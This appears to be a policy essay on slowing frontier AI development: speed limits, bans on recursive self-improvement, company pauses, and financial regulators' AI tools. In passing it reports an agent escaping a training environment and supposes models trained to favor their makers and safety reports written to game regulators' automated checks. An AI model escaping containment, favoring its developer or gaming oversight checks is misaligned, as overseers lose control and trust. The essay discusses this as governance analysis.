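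Outsiders would need to see models long before release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the capability index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Kaplan wants the embedded evaluators to check such models, but the evaluators can only report what they find. Companies would also need legal advice before agreeing to hold back their products together, since competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.

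A statute could provide the missing authority, and OpenAI has asked for one. Writing on the company's behalf, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments", and wants governments to set shared conditions for when development should slow or stop. The SAFE AI Act would partly do this by letting the new federal regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unlike under Altman and Brockman's thresholds, a company could continue indefinitely under such a limit if it went slowly enough.

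Suppose the regulator allowed a rise of 12 points a year on Anthropic's index. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026 and another Claude model, Opus 5.5, scored 177.4 in September, a gain of 7.5 points in three months. Under the limit, that gain would have taken seven and a half months, until early 2027. Evaluators would have had about four and a half extra months, but the company could then have moved to the higher score without proving anything about safety.

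Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement. A ban is simpler than a speed limit and targets the process most likely to make every other response time too long, but its scope is hard to define. Lehane writes that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. A ban that covered only fully autonomous self-improvement would change nothing now, and a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step without understanding it. Banning all AI assistance, however, would stop engineers from using ordinary coding tools.

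A workable ban would probably have to set a limit between those extremes, such as a maximum share of research that AI may do on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These would be useful starting points, but a company that measures its own share has to decide which research counts as AI-led, and it could report a lower figure by describing the same work differently.

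### Pauses, rivals and the cost of delay

Companies have already slowed down without a law requiring it. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost." It was the company's second pause in training since July. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making models behave as intended. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

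These pauses show that stopping is technically easy. But they were much weaker than the biologists' halt of 1974, which the whole field observed, because each company chose its own dates and conditions and its rivals could carry on. Amodei has suggested a more regular delay. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could study it first. This might be the easiest slowdown to verify, since an evaluator inside the company could check when researchers gained access to the model.

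Deciding when to resume is harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict threshold would become a permanent ban or, more likely, companies would lower the standard of proof when waiting became too expensive. Altman and Brockman's plan gives researchers more time to solve Pearl's problem, but that may not be enough.

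Stein-Perlman also objects that limiting finished models would let companies keep improving their methods. Capability could then jump when the limit ended or a rival stole those methods. He prefers caps on the computing power companies may use. But countries cannot easily check whether others are complying with either kind of limit. Nothing outside a data centre reveals a model's perplexity the way seismometers abroad can reveal a nuclear test. To check a cap on computing, inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were running.

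Chinese developers might therefore catch up while American ones waited. Some of their progress comes from following the American frontier, so a slower frontier would probably slow them too, though by less. A short pause does little harm if the leader is many months ahead and protects its models from theft, which is one reason the security work in Anthropic's delay matters. A limit lasting years would need China's agreement. Xi's statement that people must keep control of AI makes talks conceivable, but neither government has offered the other the inspections that a limit would require.

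Delay also has drawbacks at home. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He still called it absurd to race ahead regardless of the consequences. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. If new models were limited, defenders could still use existing ones, which can already find flaws faster than many organisations can repair them. Delay could also harm sick people waiting for a treatment that a better model might have found, but nobody can measure that harm in advance.

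Slowing AI helps more with timing than with the other two tests, knowledge and compliance, because every response becomes faster relative to the technology. It helps with knowledge only if researchers use the extra time well, and with compliance only if a legislature makes the limit binding. Writing that law would use up the time the limit is meant to save.

### What financial regulators have built

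Financial regulators have used AI for years, because they receive more data than their staff can read. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has scanned about 100,000 new websites a day for signs of fraud. Its software picks out suspicious sites, and staff decide which need a warning or a takedown request. The FCA has also built a tool that tests whether banks catch customers under sanctions. The tool feeds artificial data containing sanctioned names to a bank's screening software and checks which names it flags. By September 2023 the FCA had assessed the sanctions controls of more than ninety firms.

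After the FCA intervened, firms changed or withdrew 573 misleading financial promotions in 2021, 8,582 in 2022, 10,008 in 2023 and 19,766 in 2024. The FCA attributed the 2022 increase partly to better digital tools. But it was also pressing firms harder, and its powers over cryptocurrency advertising grew in 2023, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise came from software. They also don't measure how much money consumers kept as a result.

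Other supervisors have similar tools. The European Central Bank uses Athena to search and compare documents about the banks it supervises, and Heimdall to read the questionnaires for vetting bank executives. The Monetary Authority of Singapore built Apollo to help investigators judge whether a pattern of trades looks like manipulation.

In a 2017 speech, Scott Bauguess, then the SEC's deputy chief economist, said that in tests on past data, the agency's algorithms were five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might justify a referral to its enforcement staff. If 2 per cent of all filings deserved a referral, 10 per cent of those picked by such a tool would deserve one, and the other 90 per cent would be false alarms. The tool would still be a great help to an examiner who would otherwise choose filings at random, but it would be too inaccurate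 to justify punishing anyone automatically.

In a more ambitious 2023 experiment called Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, combined payment data from many institutions and used machine learning to look for money laundering. The best methods found up to three times as many complex schemes as separate banks applying fixed rules, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. The data was artificial, and the researchers already knew which payments were laundering, so real criminals would probably be harder to catch.

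An AI regulator could borrow the FCA's sanctions test most directly. It could send prepared cases to a company's monitoring system and count how many the system caught, which would show more than a written description. The SEC's approach would transfer less well. Financial regulators can train an algorithm on decades of past misconduct, whereas the European AI Office has only a few incidents and no completed cases against frontier developers.

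### Better agencies or better excuses

Nicholas Caputo of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative thinks AI could make government agencies both more capable and more accountable. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, and AI could make the agency more capable by helping staff design the next range faster and check it for mistakes. At the European AI Office, AI could compare each company's safety report with its earlier reports and incident records. These tools would improve as frontier models did, unlike a one-time addition of 38 posts.

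Accountability could improve as well. An agency can keep a complete record of its questions to a model, the evidence the model used and the model's answers. A judge or member of parliament could then rerun a case with one fact changed to see whether the advice changes, which is impossible with an official's memory of a past decision. However, the agency would have to keep the same version of the model and open its records to outsiders. The reason a model gives for its answer also may not be what produced it.

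James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, replies that unless agencies' incentives changed, they would use AI to make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. His warning fits what Richard Williams, a former Food and Drug Administration economist, heard when he interviewed economists at several American agencies for *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (2008). Some of them said that officials chose a rule first and expected the analysis to support it. With a good language model, those officials could get a long, polished cost-benefit study in an afternoon, and critics would have to read more to find its weak assumptions.

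The pollution auditors in Gujarat are good evidence for Broughel's side, because new incentives made them much more truthful without better instruments. But his argument is weaker where somebody can check the answer. For example, an FCA official gains little from a tool that flags harmless websites, because staff look at the sites and see the mistake. Broughel's worry applies most to decisions like approving a frontier model, where a good-looking report protects officials who may not learn for years whether they were right.

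Caputo and Broughel may therefore disagree less than they seem to. A legislature could require an agency to publish its evidence and the instructions it gave the model, let outsiders run the analysis with other assumptions, and later compare its forecasts with what happened. These rules would change the agency's incentives as well as its tools. The legislature would have to impose them, because an agency that wanted to shield a decision from criticism would be unlikely to adopt them voluntarily.

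Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi have a more basic doubt about whether AI can replace the social part of a bureaucracy's work. They study bureaucracy as a social technology, a way for large societies to organise information and act on it. Officials process documents, but they also bring opposing groups to a settlement and give people a reason to accept a decision they dislike. A model could have summarised in minutes the testimony on gene splicing given to the Cambridge review board, but residents had reason to trust the board's conclusions because their neighbours had listened and asked the questions.

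Their doubt also applies to how much time AI would save. Suppose an agency needs 24 months to make a rule, and reading, analysis and drafting take up 40 per cent of that time. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster, the rule still takes about 15 months, because hearings, bargaining, comment periods and political approval take as long as before. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about 19-fold in 15 months, compared with 100-fold in 24. That is a large improvement, but the rule would still be written for much weaker models than the ones it governed.

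Many of the longest delays came mainly from disagreement, not analysis. American exchanges argued for years about who would design and pay for the consolidated audit trail, and Congress had a frontier AI bill but could not agree on what to do about state laws. AI might find a compromise that nobody had thought of, but the people involved would still have to want one.

Regulators would also depend on the companies they supervise, which make most of the best models and could raise the price, withdraw a product or train a model to favor its maker. A regulator could reduce this danger by checking important conclusions with models from several developers, or by running an open model on its own computers and accepting somewhat weaker results. Companies could also use AI to write safety reports that pass the regulator's automatic checks. Financial fraudsters have long changed their methods after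 learning what triggers an alarm.

Giving regulators AI would help them most with timing and with getting some kinds of knowledge, for example by finding a false statement in thousands of pages or building a harder test. Regulators still would not know how to guarantee a model's behaviour, and neither do the companies with the best models and the most researchers. They would also gain no new legal powers, so AISI still could not stop a release, however quickly it found a danger.
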